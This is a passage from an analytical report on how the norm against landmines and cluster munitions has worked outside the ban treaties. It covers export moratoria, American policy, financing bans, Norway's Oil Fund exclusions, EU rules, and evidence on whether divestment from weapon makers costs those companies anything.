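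After a private warning, 17 of 47 companies made the pledge, but only three of the remaining 30 did so over the next three years. The firms that found a pledge easy had presumably made one already, and campaigners had no contract to attack because no mines were in production. Even so, the treaty's success had no visible effect on the companies that had refused. The threat of exposure seems to have persuaded more companies than exposure itself, at least among suppliers that had other business and cared little about landmine work.

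### Export halts by governments outside the treaty

Governments gave up more than companies did, because some stopped exports that still had buyers. The United States exported 4.4 million antipersonnel mines between 1969 and 1992, more than half of them to Iran. In October 1992 President George H. W. Bush signed a one-year moratorium on all such exports, which Senator Patrick Leahy and Representative Lane Evans had proposed. Congress extended it several times, and the Clinton administration declared it permanent in January 1997.

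The moratorium cost American manufacturers a small but real amount of export revenue. Self-destructing mines could sell for fifty times the price of simple ones, and foreign demand for them was growing. Greece, South Korea, Taiwan, the Netherlands and Türkiye bought at least $24.7 million worth of American scatterable mines between 1985 and 1992, about $3 million a year. South Korea, Taiwan and Türkiye did not sign the treaty in 1997, so they could lawfully have kept buying. Falling military demand at home cannot explain the moratorium, because the United States still wanted the mines for its own forces. The moratorium became law in the same month that six organisations launched the international campaign, so the credit belongs mainly to a few members of Congress and the activists around them.

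Other exporters followed, and by April 1997 more than 50 countries had said they would not export antipersonnel mines. Human Rights Watch had known of no major exports anywhere for more than two years. A year later Hogendoorn reported that China, Russia, Pakistan, Israel, Egypt and Singapore had declared export moratoria, although none of them had signed the treaty. Among known exporters, only Iran, Iraq, Serbia and Vietnam had not declared one. China and Russia were probably the world's two largest producers, so their moratoria were a much bigger change than anything the American companies had done.

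Several things besides stigma could explain it. The simplest mines sold for a few dollars, and world output of conventional mines had been worth $50 million to $200 million a year. Armies already had more than 100 million mines in storage, and the proxy wars that had used so many were ending. A government could win approval abroad by giving up a trade that earned it little.

The declarations were also weaker than treaty obligations because each was a domestic policy that a government could reverse at will. Hogendoorn doubted that many of these governments could or would control their arms factories, and in Russia factory managers made many of the export decisions themselves. The evidence concerns open trade, since secret transfers are even harder to rule out. The United States, for example, is widely believed to have covertly supplied mines to rebels in Afghanistan and Angola in the 1980s.

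The halt in exports did last, however. Petrova describes a de facto global ban on transfers from the mid-1990s until November 2024, when the United States decided to send mines to Ukraine. The halt began before the treaty, which therefore cannot have caused it but may well have prolonged it. As more countries joined and fewer were left to buy mines, exporters outside the treaty had less and less reason to break their promises not to export.

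Production outside the treaty changed less than trade did. More than 50 countries had once made antipersonnel mines, and by 2023 the campaign's researchers listed 12, but most of that decline came from states that joined. Hogendoorn named 20 producers that had not signed in December 1997. Belarus, Iraq, Türkiye, Ukraine and Yugoslavia (through its successor states) later joined. Eleven of the other 15 are still listed as producers, and only Egypt, Israel, Taiwan and the United States have left the list without joining. Four out of 15 is a modest record for the norm's influence on states outside the treaty, and the United States had already stopped production because its stockpiles were full.

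### American policy from 1994 to 2022

The norm against antipersonnel mines has affected the United States more than any other country outside the ban treaty, but its effect there is also the most ambiguous. In 1994 Clinton became the first world leader to call for the "eventual elimination" of these mines. In May 1996 he promised to lead a global effort to ban them, but kept the right to produce self-destructing types and reserved older mines for Korea. That December the UN General Assembly voted 156 to none for an American resolution urging states to vigorously pursue a ban treaty. The following month the administration chose to pursue one through the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva, which was notoriously slow, instead of joining Canada's negotiations.

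Pentagon planners and the campaign's supporters in Congress changed some of what the military bought. Volcano had always scattered antipersonnel and anti-tank mines together. Schwartz told Human Rights Watch in August 1996 that the Pentagon had asked Alliant to rework it as a purely anti-tank weapon. Earlier that year Congress had passed a one-year moratorium on using antipersonnel mines, to begin in February 1999. The moratorium never took effect, but the Army bought 13,000 anti-tank-only Volcano mines for about $46 million, partly in response to it. Human Rights Watch inferred that the Army had once been ready to do without Volcano's antipersonnel mines.

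Officials sometimes renamed a weapon. The Claymore is an American mine that a soldier can fire by remote control or rig with a tripwire. The Pentagon had classed it as an antipersonnel mine, but began calling it a "command-detonated munition" as the campaign gained support. The new name is accurate when a soldier fires the mine, but not when a victim trips the wire. The change is fairly good evidence of stigma, since officials would have had little reason to make it if the old term carried no shame. It also shows that renaming a weapon is an easy way to avoid the stigma.

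Clinton aimed to join the treaty by 2006 if the Pentagon found alternatives. George W. Bush dropped that aim in 2004 but ordered the military to stop using long-lived mines after 2010. Obama imposed restrictions, Trump loosened them, and in 2022 the Biden administration declared that it meant to join the treaty eventually. Throughout, the United States kept to the treaty's bans on use and transfer in practice, with the single exception in Afghanistan. Petrova takes this as evidence that stigma affected American policy, and it fits Bower's account of officials trapped by their own concessions.

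This reading has good support, because the bans on use and transfer survived presidents who disliked the treaty. But the American military also had its own reasons to turn against mines. Mines had caused a third of American casualties in Vietnam and again in the 1991 Gulf War. In September 1993, when the campaign was less than a year old, Alfred Gray, a former commandant of the Marine Corps, told a conference of the mine industry that American mines killed more Americans than anyone else. He knew of no case in Korea, Vietnam, Panama or the Gulf in which they had really channelled an enemy. Fifteen retired officers, including Norman Schwarzkopf, who had commanded American forces in the Gulf War, made a similar case in a newspaper advertisement in 1996. By then campaigners could use such doubts, but they had not created all of them.

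Petrova also accepts that stigma restrained the United States more than other military powers. In *Follow-up initiatives and challenges*, which she wrote for a European Union course from EUNPDC eLearning, she attributes this partly to American predominance after the Cold War, and notes that campaigners have little reach in non-democratic states.

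## Laws and fund rules against financing the makers

The United States joined neither treaty, so neither could forbid Textron to make cluster bombs. But Textron, like other listed arms makers, raises money from banks and investors in many countries, a good number of which did join. A state party has no authority over a manufacturer in Rhode Island, but it can order banks on its own territory not to lend to that manufacturer. Campaigners want more of these laws, known as financing bans, and argue that the treaties already require them.

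### The ban on assistance

Under Article 1(1)(c) of the Convention on Cluster Munitions, each state party undertakes never to "assist, encourage or induce anyone" to do something the convention prohibits. The Mine Ban Treaty has almost the same clause, with the words "in any way" added. Neither clause mentions money. The campaigners' argument that the cluster clause nevertheless covers investment has four steps:

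1. The clause applies to help given to "anyone", which includes a company in a country outside the convention.
2. Making cluster munitions is an activity that the convention prohibits to its members, so a state party may not help such a company to make them.
3. Lending to the company, or investing in it, helps it to make them.
4. Article 9 requires each state party to prevent and punish prohibited activities by people under its jurisdiction, so it must stop its banks and investors as well as its own ministries.

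The disagreement is mostly about whether financing a company counts as helping it make banned weapons. One objection is that investors finance whole companies, and a company like Textron makes mostly aircraft and vehicles. The usual reply is that money is interchangeable. Suppose a company has $100 million in cash and wants to build a $100 million aircraft plant and a $5 million cluster bomb line. If a bank lends it $100 million for the plant, the company can spend its own cash on the bombs. Without the loan, it couldn't pay for both. The reply works for this example, but the same reasoning would also rule out buying an aircraft from the company, since that gives it interchangeable money too. Nobody thinks the convention forbids that.

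A second objection is that buying existing shares does not finance the company. When a pension fund buys Textron shares on the stock exchange, the money goes to the previous owner. Investors and lenders provide money to the company only through new shares, new bonds and loans. Supporters of a broad reading answer that demand for existing shares keeps their price up, which lets the company raise new money on better terms. That is true in principle, but one fund's purchases have a very small effect.

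A shareholder is also a part-owner, however, and ownership may matter more when the shareholder is a state. In 2002 a legal commission advising the Norwegian government concluded that the state's small holding in Singapore Technologies Engineering, which then made antipersonnel mines, could breach the assistance clause of the Mine Ban Treaty. The government sold the shares. This was an easier case than a private saver's because the commission was judging a state's own conduct.

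The third objection is that many members of the convention have never accepted the broad reading. Under the general law of treaties, later practice can settle what a treaty means if it shows that the parties agree. *Countries' best practices* (Stop Explosive Investments, 2018) counted 11 states with laws against investment and 35 that had declared investment a form of prohibited assistance. By October 2019 the second number had risen to 37 (Stop Explosive Investments, 2019), which made 48 states, fewer than half of the convention's members. Germany, Japan and Sweden have said that the convention does not prohibit investment. In 2009, British ministers told Parliament that it forbade direct financing of cluster munitions but not indirect financing.

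Governments have also argued over more direct kinds of help. In a statement carried by Common Dreams (2009), Human Rights Watch urged governments to treat the ban on assistance as broad and absolute, and criticised Australia, Canada and Britain for reading it more narrowly. Bonnie Docherty, a researcher at the organisation, warned that loopholes would let states "load and prime the gun, so long as they didn't pull the trigger". Common Dreams (2024) carried a report that the United States had sent cluster munitions to Ukraine from an American base in Germany, which has joined the treaty. If members cannot agree on whether a government assists when a shipment crosses its territory, they are unlikely to agree on whether a pension fund assists by owning shares in a manufacturer.

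The clause most plausibly covers a bank that lends money specifically for making cluster munitions. It may also cover a general loan to a company that the bank knows is making them. It is hard to argue that the clause covers shares bought from another investor. Governments can act without settling these questions, because a state may restrict its own banks whether or not the convention requires it.

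### What national laws prohibit

Only 12 state parties to the Convention on Cluster Munitions have laws that prohibit investment in the weapons, one more than in 2018, according to a background note from the convention's secretariat (2026). More could follow, since Cluster Munition Monitor's *Major Findings* (2025) lists 22 state parties that are planning or drafting laws to carry out the convention. However, the last country to pass such a law was Niue, in 2021.

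The laws vary a great deal in how much they prohibit, as seven of them show.

| Country and year | What the law forbids | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Belgium, 2007 | Giving loans or guarantees to companies that make antipersonnel mines or submunitions, and buying their securities for one's own account | Exempts index funds and loans for unrelated projects |
| Ireland, 2008 | Investing public money in makers of mines or cluster munitions, directly or through funds | Does not cover private money; allows derivatives based on an index |
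| Luxembourg, 2009 | Knowingly financing cluster munitions | Refers to the weapons, not to the companies that make them |
| New Zealand, 2009 | Providing or investing money for the development or production of cluster munitions | The investor must intend or know that the money will serve that purpose |
| Netherlands, 2013 | Lending to companies that make, sell or distribute cluster munitions, and buying their securities | Exempts loans for unrelated projects, and indexes and outside funds in which such companies make up less than 5 percent |
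| Switzerland, 2013 | Directly financing mines, cluster munitions, or nuclear, biological or chemical weapons | Covers shares and bonds only if the buyer is trying to get around the ban on direct financing |
| Italy, 2021 | Financing companies involved with mines or cluster munitions, including by buying their shares | Penalties fall on financial firms and their managers |

The 11 states in the 2018 count also included Liechtenstein, Spain, Samoa, Saint Kitts and Nevis, and Italy. Italy was included because its 2011 law ratifying the convention already punished financial help for cluster munitions. Its 2021 law added rules specifically for banks, insurers and funds.

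The laws differ most in whether they target the weapon or the company. New Zealand's law targets the weapon. A fund manager there who buys shares in a conglomerate can say that nobody knows which product the money will support, and buying shares on an exchange usually funds none of the company's products. Luxembourg's wording leaves a similar defence open. The Swiss law lets investors hold shares in a cluster bomb maker unless they are using them to disguise a loan. The Belgian, Dutch and Italian laws target the company, so they apply whatever the company does with the money.

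Laws that target companies also have gaps. Belgium's law covers what a bank buys for itself but not what it buys for clients. The Dutch law exempts investments in an index if cluster munitions makers account for less than 5 percent of it. A broad stock index contains hundreds or thousands of companies, and the few that make cluster munitions fall far below that share, so the exemption covers almost every ordinary index fund. Index funds are among the largest shareholders in most listed companies.

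Ireland and Luxembourg are Europe's two largest investment fund centres, so their laws could have had the widest effect. But Ireland's investment provisions apply only to public money, and even there the government's investors need only "endeavour to avoid" the companies. If they already hold shares in one, they must either sell or satisfy themselves that it intends to stop. Before investing in a fund run by someone else, they must check that the money is unlikely to end up with such a company. The provisions place no such duties on the thousands of private funds registered in Dublin.

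Enforcement is weak. Belgium's law required the government to publish a list of the companies concerned, so that banks would know whom to refuse. Campaigners were still waiting for the list more than ten years later. In New Zealand, Luxembourg and Switzerland, investors who break the law face prison, but a prosecutor would have to prove what they knew or intended. The Netherlands made its financial markets regulator responsible for enforcement. Italy gave that role to its central bank and its insurance and pension supervisors, which can fine a firm up to €1.5 million. No prosecution or fine under any of these laws appears to be on public record.

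This could mean that the laws work, since banks' compliance departments avoid legal risk without waiting for a fine. It could also mean that the laws require little that investors were not already doing. Ireland provides some evidence for the second explanation. Before the country ratified the convention, its state pension reserve fund announced that it would withdraw from six makers of cluster munitions, according to Stop Explosive Investments. Nobody has a good estimate of what investors would have done without the laws.

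The United States, where the largest arms makers raise most of their money, has no financing ban, and neither does Japan. Britain bans only direct financing. A company that loses its Belgian and Dutch lenders can usually find others, so the laws probably do more by causing trouble and embarrassment than by cutting off money.

### How Norway's fund excludes a company

Norway has no financing ban, but it runs the most influential exclusion list, a list of companies that an investor will not hold. Norges Bank, the central bank, manages the Government Pension Fund Global, often called the Oil Fund, which invests the state's petroleum revenue abroad. The fund is the world's largest sovereign wealth fund, and at the end of 2025 it owned shares in about 7,200 companies. Because the state owns the fund, the government can choose what it holds without anyone having to decide whether a private investor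 is "assisting" anybody.

The Council on Ethics' *Annual Report 2025* (2026) describes the procedure that applied until November 2025. The Council is an independent body of five members with a small secretariat. The Ministry of Finance sets its guidelines, which contain two sets of criteria. The conduct-based criteria cover actions such as damaging the environment or violating human rights, and they require a judgement about how serious the harm is and how closely the company is involved. The product-based criteria cover any company that develops or produces antipersonnel mines, cluster munitions, nuclear weapons or several other kinds of weapon, or key components for them, either itself or through a company it controls.

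The fund sets a minimum share of revenue for excluding coal companies but not for weapons makers. A conglomerate that earns a thousandth of its income from cluster bombs therefore qualifies for exclusion just as a specialist does. The objection that investors finance a whole company, not its bombs specifically, is irrelevant because the fund is deciding what it is willing to profit from and does not have to show that its money pays for the bombs.

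A case went through these steps:

1. An outside monitoring service searched the fund's holdings for companies that made listed products and reported them to the Council, which assessed every one.
2. The Council wrote to the company with questions. It regarded a failure to answer as a possible sign of higher risk.
3. If the company met the criterion, the Council recommended exclusion to Norges Bank. Companies accused of bad conduct could comment on a draft first, but makers of listed products did not get a draft.
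4. Norges Bank decided. If it agreed, it sold the holding and published its decision, along with the Council's reasons.
5. The exclusion had no end date. A company that had stopped making the product could ask the Council to look again, and Norges Bank could readmit it on the Council's advice.

In April 2024, for example, the Council recommended excluding the American company General Dynamics because it made key components for nuclear weapons. Norges Bank excluded it that September. According to the Council, the product criteria left "little room for manoeuvre", and exclusions under them were almost automatic.

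This makes the fund's decisions useful evidence, because a company could not keep its place by having a good reputation or promising to improve. To be readmitted, it had to stop production and satisfy the Council that it had. Readmission was uncertain, however. Six excluded companies asked for reassessment in 2025, and Norges Bank readmitted none that year, one in 2024 and two in 2023. In 2025 the Council also recommended that one company be excluded for nuclear weapons instead of cluster munitions. The company had presumably stopped making cluster munitions, but the fund's rules gave it no financial reason to do so, because its nuclear weapons work would have kept it excluded anyway.

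The list also does not cover all producers, because the Council examined only companies in which the fund had already invested and had no reason to look at state factories or unlisted firms. By the end of 2025 the fund had excluded 115 companies on the Council's advice, counting exclusions for any reason.

### The suspension of 2025 and the review of 2026

This procedure is no longer in force. In the summer of 2025 a political fight broke out in Norway over the fund's shares in Israeli companies involved in the war in Gaza. The fund sold some of those shares, and in the autumn Finance Minister Jens Stoltenberg, a former secretary general of NATO, called for a review of the guidelines. On 4 November parliament asked the government to conduct the review. European Pensions' *Norway's parliament votes to suspend ethical guidelines for GPFG* reports that parliament voted 85 to 17 to suspend the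 guidelines in the meantime, so that the fund could remain a "broad, global index fund".

Three days later the government adopted temporary rules, set out in the Norwegian Ministry of Finance's *Interim ethical guidelines for the Government Pension Fund Global* (2026). Antipersonnel mines and cluster munitions are still among the criteria, but when a company meets one, the Council now only informs Norges Bank, which takes the information into account when it deals with the company as a shareholder. Norges Bank can lift existing exclusions but has no procedure for adding new ones. It must publish decisions to lift exclusions, while the Council's findings about other companies stay private.

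Companies that the fund had already excluded for making cluster munitions therefore remain excluded, but a listed company that starts making them now is not. The timing is awkward, because Washington appears to be planning new production and several European governments want mines again, but that is not why the rules were suspended. The suspension arose from a dispute about other companies and other criteria, and it ended the automatic exclusion for mines and cluster munitions because they were covered by the same general ethical framework. A separate law against financing those weapons, like the Dutch one, would not have been exposed to that risk.

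A committee under Svein Gjedrem, a former governor of Norges Bank, delivered its proposals for permanent rules on 15 October 2026. *Norges Bank could take on greater responsibility for Oil Fund ethics* (NHH, 2026) summarises them; one of the committee's members teaches at NHH, a Norwegian business school. The Council would still assess companies but would no longer recommend what to do about them. Norges Bank would generally first use its position as a shareholder to try to change a company's behaviour, and could exclude the company if that failed. The bank would still publish exclusions and the reasons for them. According to *Vil ikke skjerpe oljefondets klimakrav* (Tveitdal, 2026), financial considerations could sometimes outweigh ethical ones, because the committee thinks that excluding many companies could reduce the fund's long-term returns.

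The committee also wants to let the fund invest in companies that make nuclear weapons for Norway's allies the United States, Britain and France. NHH reports no similar exception for mines or cluster munitions, so the committee evidently distinguishes between weapons that NATO relies on and weapons that most of its members have renounced. The change could still let the fund buy shares again in former makers of cluster munitions, such as the company whose ground for exclusion the Council wanted to change, if that company is American.

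None of this is settled, because the government will consult on the report before making its own proposal. *Oil Fund ethics review stirs up a storm* (Norway's News in English, 2026) reports that the Greens and the Socialist Left, whose votes the minority Labour government needs for its budget, attacked the nuclear proposal, as did some Labour politicians. The Progress Party welcomed it and argued that the fund should not be an instrument of foreign policy. If the final rules let Norges Bank choose freely between talking to a mine maker and selling its shares, companies will find exclusion less predictable than under the old rules and have less reason to take it into account in advance.

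### European Union rules

The European Union has no general ban on financing these weapons. Its sustainable finance rules require investors to disclose such holdings, and they restrict which funds can call themselves sustainable.

Fund managers who report on the harmful effects of their investments must disclose what share of their money is in companies that make or sell "controversial weapons", meaning antipersonnel mines, cluster munitions, and chemical and biological weapons. The rule lets them keep those investments. The EU's two official types of climate index must exclude every company involved with controversial weapons. Since May 2025, guidelines from the European Securities and Markets Authority, the EU's markets regulator, have extended that exclusion to existing funds that use words such as "sustainable" or "ESG" (environmental, social and governance) in their names. A fund can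 still hold shares in a maker of cluster munitions if its name avoids such words.

The rules for climate indexes defined "controversial weapons" by reference to treaties, United Nations principles and national laws rather than by a list, so index providers had to decide whether nuclear weapons or depleted uranium counted. When European governments began to rearm, arms companies and some governments complained that this vagueness made investors avoid the whole defence industry. In June 2025 the European Commission proposed to replace the term with "prohibited weapons", a closed list of the four kinds that managers already had to report. A weapon is included if a treaty to which most EU members belong expressly bans it.

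The rearmament drive has thus narrowed the category, but mines and cluster munitions are still in it. Nuclear weapons are not, because only Austria, Ireland and Malta among the EU's members have joined the treaty that bans them. Even after the recent withdrawals, 22 of the 27 members are still in the Mine Ban Treaty, and 19 are in the treaty banning cluster munitions. So a Polish or Finnish company that starts making antipersonnel mines, legally and for its own country's army, would be a maker of prohibited weapons under the Commission's definition, and funds in Paris or Amsterdam that call themselves sustainable would have to avoid it. These funds would be applying the majority's treaty commitments to companies in member states that the treaty no longer binds.

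## Divestment: whether investors left and what it cost the companies

Financing bans and exclusion lists can change what a company makes only if investors withdraw and their withdrawal hurts the company. Campaigners against cluster munitions argue that investors withdrew in large numbers. Their evidence comes from nine reports that PAX, a Dutch peace organisation, published between 2009 and 2018. Nobody else has tried to add up the money.

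### How PAX counted

*Worldwide Investments in Cluster Munitions* (Beenes and Uiterwaal, 2018), the last of the nine reports, defines a producer as any company that makes cluster munitions or their key components, however little of its turnover comes from them. It counts every loan to such a company, every issue of new shares or bonds that a bank underwrites (helps the company sell), and the shares and bonds that investors hold for themselves or for clients.

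PAX's researchers never found a loan made specifically to produce cluster munitions, so PAX would have had nothing to report if it had counted only money meant for the weapons. Laws that mainly forbid loans of that kind, like Switzerland's, therefore forbid something banks apparently don't do.

The broad definition makes the totals large because it counts a fund's entire investment in Textron, even if the fund bought the shares for the helicopter business. PAX's *Key Findings* (2017) lists Textron's own pension fund as the sixth-largest investor in cluster munitions producers, with $1.06 billion.

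Other rules leave money out of PAX's total. PAX dropped any producer for which it could find no investors, which removed most state-owned and privately owned makers. The Indian missile maker Bharat Dynamics, previously wholly state-owned, joined the list in 2018, the year its shares began trading, probably because its ownership had changed and not its products. PAX also ignored holdings below 1 percent of a company's shares or bonds, or 0.1 percent for Asian companies. *Explosive Investments* (Graf 2022), a legal study from Ruhr University Bochum, concludes that the reports probably understate the total by a wide margin and fall short of scientific standards, mostly because so little information is public.

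### Why the total fell in 2018

The 2017 report found 166 investors with $31 billion in cluster munitions producers, and the 2018 report found 88 with $8.7 billion. PAX's *Precipitous drop in cluster munitions investments shows impact of global ban* (2018) quoted the director of the Cluster Munition Coalition, who saw the drop as proof that financial institutions everywhere were rejecting the weapon.

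Beenes and Uiterwaal are more careful, attributing the fall largely to the removal from the list of two American companies, Textron and Orbital ATK (the successor to the mine maker Alliant Techsystems). Both companies had announced that they no longer made cluster munitions. PAX's press releases differ on how much this mattered. One attributes the fall "in part" to the two companies, and the other, *New report shows divestment from cluster bombs works* (2018), attributes it "mainly" to them.

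"Mainly" is more accurate. Stop Explosive Investments' *Textron to end the production of cluster munitions* (2016) reported that 49 institutions had invested $12.4 billion in Textron alone. The total for all seven producers that year was $28 billion, according to the Cluster Munition Coalition (2016). The totals for all nine editions show how much the figure depends on which companies are listed.

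| Edition | Companies listed | Total (US$ billion) | Changes to the list since the previous edition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | 8 | 20 | First edition |
| 2010 | 7 | 43 | Roketsan left |
| 2011 | 8 | 39 | L-3 left; Norinco and Splav joined |
| 2012 | 8 | 43 | None |
| 2013 | 7 | 24 | Lockheed Martin and Splav left; China Aerospace Science and Technology joined |
| 2014 | 7 | 27 | None |
| 2016 | 7 | 28 | Singapore Technologies Engineering left; China Aerospace Science and Industry joined |
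| 2017 | 6 | 31 | China Aerospace Science and Technology left |
| 2018 | 7 | 8.7 | Textron and Orbital ATK left; Avibras, Bharat Dynamics and LIG Nex1 joined |

The total fell steeply twice, each time just after a large American company left the list. In 2012 and 2014, when the list stayed the same, the total rose. Higher share prices may account for that, but if investors had left in large numbers, the total should still have fallen. The figures are rough, though. From 2009 to 2010 the total more than doubled even though one company had left the list and none had joined, probably because the researchers had found more of the existing investors.

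The number of investors was also no lower just before the two companies left than six years earlier. Netwerk Vlaanderen (2009), the Belgian group that helped write the early reports, counted 138. The Cluster Munition Coalition (2011) reported 166. PAX counted 158 in 2016 and 166 again in 2017.

Of the 166 investors in the 2017 report, 62 were still there in 2018. The other 104 dropped out for these reasons:

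- 63 had invested only in Textron or Orbital ATK.
- 26 had made loans or underwritten issues before June 2015, which was too long ago to count.
- 15 had holdings in Asian companies that had fallen below the 0.1 percent threshold.

Probably only the last group had sold anything, and they may not have sold everything. When ten investors dropped out in the same way a year earlier, PAX noted that most had sold just enough to fall below the threshold. The 26 lenders may have refused new loans, but it is just as possible that the companies didn't ask for any.

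Meanwhile, 26 investors joined the list. Twelve had money in the three newly listed companies, ten had bought shares or bonds or reached the threshold, and four had lent money or underwritten an issue. Among investors that acted during the year, about as many moved towards the remaining producers as away from them.

Investors had not abandoned the two American companies either. In an appendix, Beenes and Uiterwaal list more than 80 institutions that still financed Textron or Orbital ATK in 2018. The appendix covers these companies because both still held contracts to maintain or test old cluster munitions. The amounts add up to about $40 billion, which looks too high for companies of their size, and some figures seem to be in the wrong rows, but even half would be more than twice the headline total. The asset manager BlackRock had $1.25 billion in the listed producers in 2017 and only $70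 million in 2018, yet it appears in the appendix as an investor in both Textron and Orbital ATK.

The evidence on policies is better. The number of institutions with a public policy against investing in cluster munitions producers rose from 88 in 2017 to 110 in 2018. Beenes and Uiterwaal judged 48 of these policies comprehensive. The rest had gaps, most often exemptions for index funds or for money the institution managed for others.

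A policy against holding shares doesn't prove that an investor sold any, because it may never have owned them. The count of policies is also affected by language, since PAX's researchers read policies only in English and Dutch. Of the 42 institutions with comprehensive policies in 2017, 19 were Dutch. The Dutch law against financing the makers presumably also raised the Dutch share.

PAX seems to have stopped counting investors in cluster munitions makers after 2018. The Convention on Cluster Munitions still lists the December 2018 report in its publications, and the newest item from Stop Explosive Investments is a 2024 paper on how to write a good policy. PAX now counts investors in nuclear weapons makers, and its *Don’t Bank on the Bomb 2026* (2026) found 301, up from 206 a year earlier. So there are no figures on whether the war in Ukraine and European rearmament have brought investors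 back to cluster munitions.

### Whether investors in member states behaved differently

In 2018, 81 of the 88 investors came from countries outside the convention. Beenes and Uiterwaal wrote that this made the convention's effect "clearly visible". Graf, who traces both large falls in the total to companies leaving the list, also sees the small share of investors from member states as a success for the convention.

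A simpler explanation is that investors tend to favour companies in their own country, and banks lend mostly to clients they already know. All seven producers on the 2018 list were in Brazil, China, India or South Korea, none of which has joined the convention. Those four countries were home to 58 of the 88 investors, and Graf calculates that China and South Korea alone supplied about 90 percent of the money. American investors followed the same pattern, numbering 85 when two American companies were on the list and 21 a year later.

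The test is fairer without investors from the producers' four home countries. Of the remaining 30 institutions, 21 were American, seven came from member states, and the other two were from Singapore and Taiwan. The Americans had about $454 million in the seven producers, and the investors from member states had $27.5 million. American funds hold more foreign shares than any other country's, but not sixteen times as many as the funds of all the member states combined, which include Britain, Japan, Germany and Switzerland. Investors in member states therefore probably avoided these producers more than Americans did, whether because of the convention, the campaign or opinion at home. The difference was a few hundred million dollars, while local investors were supplying the companies with billions.

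The change over time is less convincing. The number of investors from member states fell from 15 in 2017 to seven in 2018. But eight of the 15 were French, German, Japanese or Spanish investors that had financed only Textron or Orbital ATK. They dropped out of the count when those companies left the list, though six still appeared in the appendix.

### What exclusion costs a company

Suppose a tenth of the world's investors refused to own a company's shares. The company gets no money when its existing shares are traded, so campaigners expect divestment to hurt it by raising its cost of capital, the yearly return it must offer to raise money. If fewer people are willing to hold the shares, the price falls until the expected return is high enough for the remaining investors to hold more. The company then gets less for any new shares it sells, and some projects are no longer worth doing.

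The economist Robert Merton's 1987 model can be used to calculate how large this effect should be. He built it for shares that some investors had never heard of, but the arithmetic is the same when investors know about a company and refuse to own it.

Let x be the company's share of the whole stock market. If everyone is willing to own it, each investor puts a fraction x of their money into it. If investors with a fraction w of all the money refuse, the others have to hold the whole company between them, so each must put in x/(1-w). That makes them more exposed to risks specific to the company, such as a failed product or a lawsuit. The return they demand for bearing those risks is the size of their holding multiplied by d, which measures how much they dislike risk, and by v, the variance of the company's yearly return that comes from causes specific to it. So the return they demand for these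 risks rises from d × v × x to d × v × x/(1-w), and the difference is the cost of exclusion:

extra return = d × x × v × w/(1-w)

For a company worth $12 billion in a world stock market worth $120 trillion, x is 0.0001. If causes specific to the company typically move its share price by about 30 percent in a year, v is 0.09. An ordinary value for d, risk aversion, is 3. If a tenth of investors refuse the shares, the extra return is 3 × 0.0001 × 0.09 × 0.1/0.9, or 0.000003, which is 0.03 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point). On $12 billion, that is $36,000 a year.

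The company bears this cost through a slightly lower share price, not a direct payment. If investors normally want a return of 8 percent a year, a permanent cost of $36,000 a year lowers the company's value by about $450,000, or 0.004 percent, which is too small to notice in a day's trading.

The cost rises slowly until almost everyone refuses:

| Share of investors refusing | Extra return (basis points) | Cost per year on $12 billion |
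|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.03 | $36,000 |
| 50% | 0.27 | $324,000 |
| 90% | 2.4 | $2.9 million |
| 99% | 27 | $32 million |

A banned weapon can easily earn a company more than that. In 2010 a representative of the Brazilian company Avibras said its income from cluster munitions was $60 million to $70 million a year. If our $12 billion company had $60 million a year in such sales and made a 10 percent profit on them, about 95 percent of investors would have to refuse its shares before the cost matched the profit.

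The model probably underestimates the cost of exclusion. It assumes that the remaining investors will buy more at a slightly lower price, but index funds hold fixed proportions and many other investors rarely trade. A large sale can therefore move a share price more than the formula predicts, at least for a while. But even if the true cost is a hundred times the formula's estimate, exclusion by a tenth of investors costs this company $3.6 million a year, which is still less than the profit on the weapons.

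The formula also assumes that investors refuse only one company. If they refuse a whole industry, the remaining investors have to hold more of many companies whose shares tend to rise and fall together, so they want a higher return. This makes little difference here, because investors who exclude only makers of mines and cluster munitions are avoiding just a handful of companies.

### What the studies have found

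Berk and van Binsbergen (2025), in *The Impact of Impact Investing*, calculated how a much broader kind of exclusion affects companies' cost of capital. Investors who choose shares on social grounds hold less than 2 percent of the American stock market, and they avoid about a quarter of all firms. On those figures, exclusion raises the avoided firms' cost of capital by 0.44 basis points. These investors would need to own more than 80 percent of the market to have a larger effect.

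The number is small because the shares of avoided and approved companies move together so closely that other investors need almost no inducement to swap one for the other. Van Binsbergen says in Knowledge at Wharton's *Engagement better than divestment for dirty companies* that the effect "just disappears".

Berk and van Binsbergen then looked for the effect in real prices, using the index tracked by Vanguard's social index fund, the largest in the world. When a company's social or environmental rating changes, it may enter or leave the index, and the fund has to buy or sell its shares. If such investors mattered much, the share price should have moved, but Berk and van Binsbergen found little change in prices or in the cost of capital. This is good evidence about ordinary ratings changes, but it doesn't test what happens when many investors exclude the same company over a single, widely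 condemned product. One index fund is also a small part of the market. Still, the result has spread doubt about divestment in general, and *Tilting the Wrong Firms* (2026) cites it as a reason to question whether investors can help sustainable companies grow by lowering their cost of capital.

The best-known evidence that exclusion costs companies money comes from tobacco, alcohol and gambling. In *The Price of Sin* (2009), Harrison Hong and Marcin Kacperczyk compared the shares of US companies in these industries with those of similar firms over several decades. Pension funds and other institutions answerable to the public held fewer of the shares, which returned roughly 3 percentage points a year more than comparable ones. If exclusion caused the whole difference, it would cost a $12 billion company $360 million a year, ten thousand times the figure from Merton's formula.

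Investors' moral objections are unlikely to have caused all of the extra return. Hong and Kacperczyk also point to the risk of lawsuits, which was very high for tobacco companies. Investors would want compensation for that risk even if they had no moral objection. In 2017 David Blitz and Frank Fabozzi found that the extra return disappears after accounting for these companies' unusually high profitability and cautious investment, since shares in companies with those traits tend to do well in any industry. A high cost of capital may have slowed tobacco companies' growth, but it didn't make them abandon cigarettes, which earned their money.

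A tobacco company would have to give up its business to win investors back, whereas Textron, a conglomerate, only had to stop making cluster bombs. Exclusion by investors is therefore a more plausible motive for a conglomerate to drop a product than for a specialist, provided that exclusion costs the company something.

Studies of the Norwegian fund suggest that divestment costs companies very little. In 2008, Roland Beck and Michael Fidora, economists at the European Central Bank, examined share prices around sales the fund had made for ethical reasons and found no evidence that the sales had moved them. *On the Price of Morals in Markets* (2018), by Andreas Hoepner and Lisa Schopohl, examined the longer-run returns of companies excluded by the Norwegian fund and by Sweden's state pension funds. If exclusion raised a company's cost of capital, its shares should have earned unusually high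 returns afterwards, but the excluded companies' returns didn't differ significantly from the funds' benchmark.

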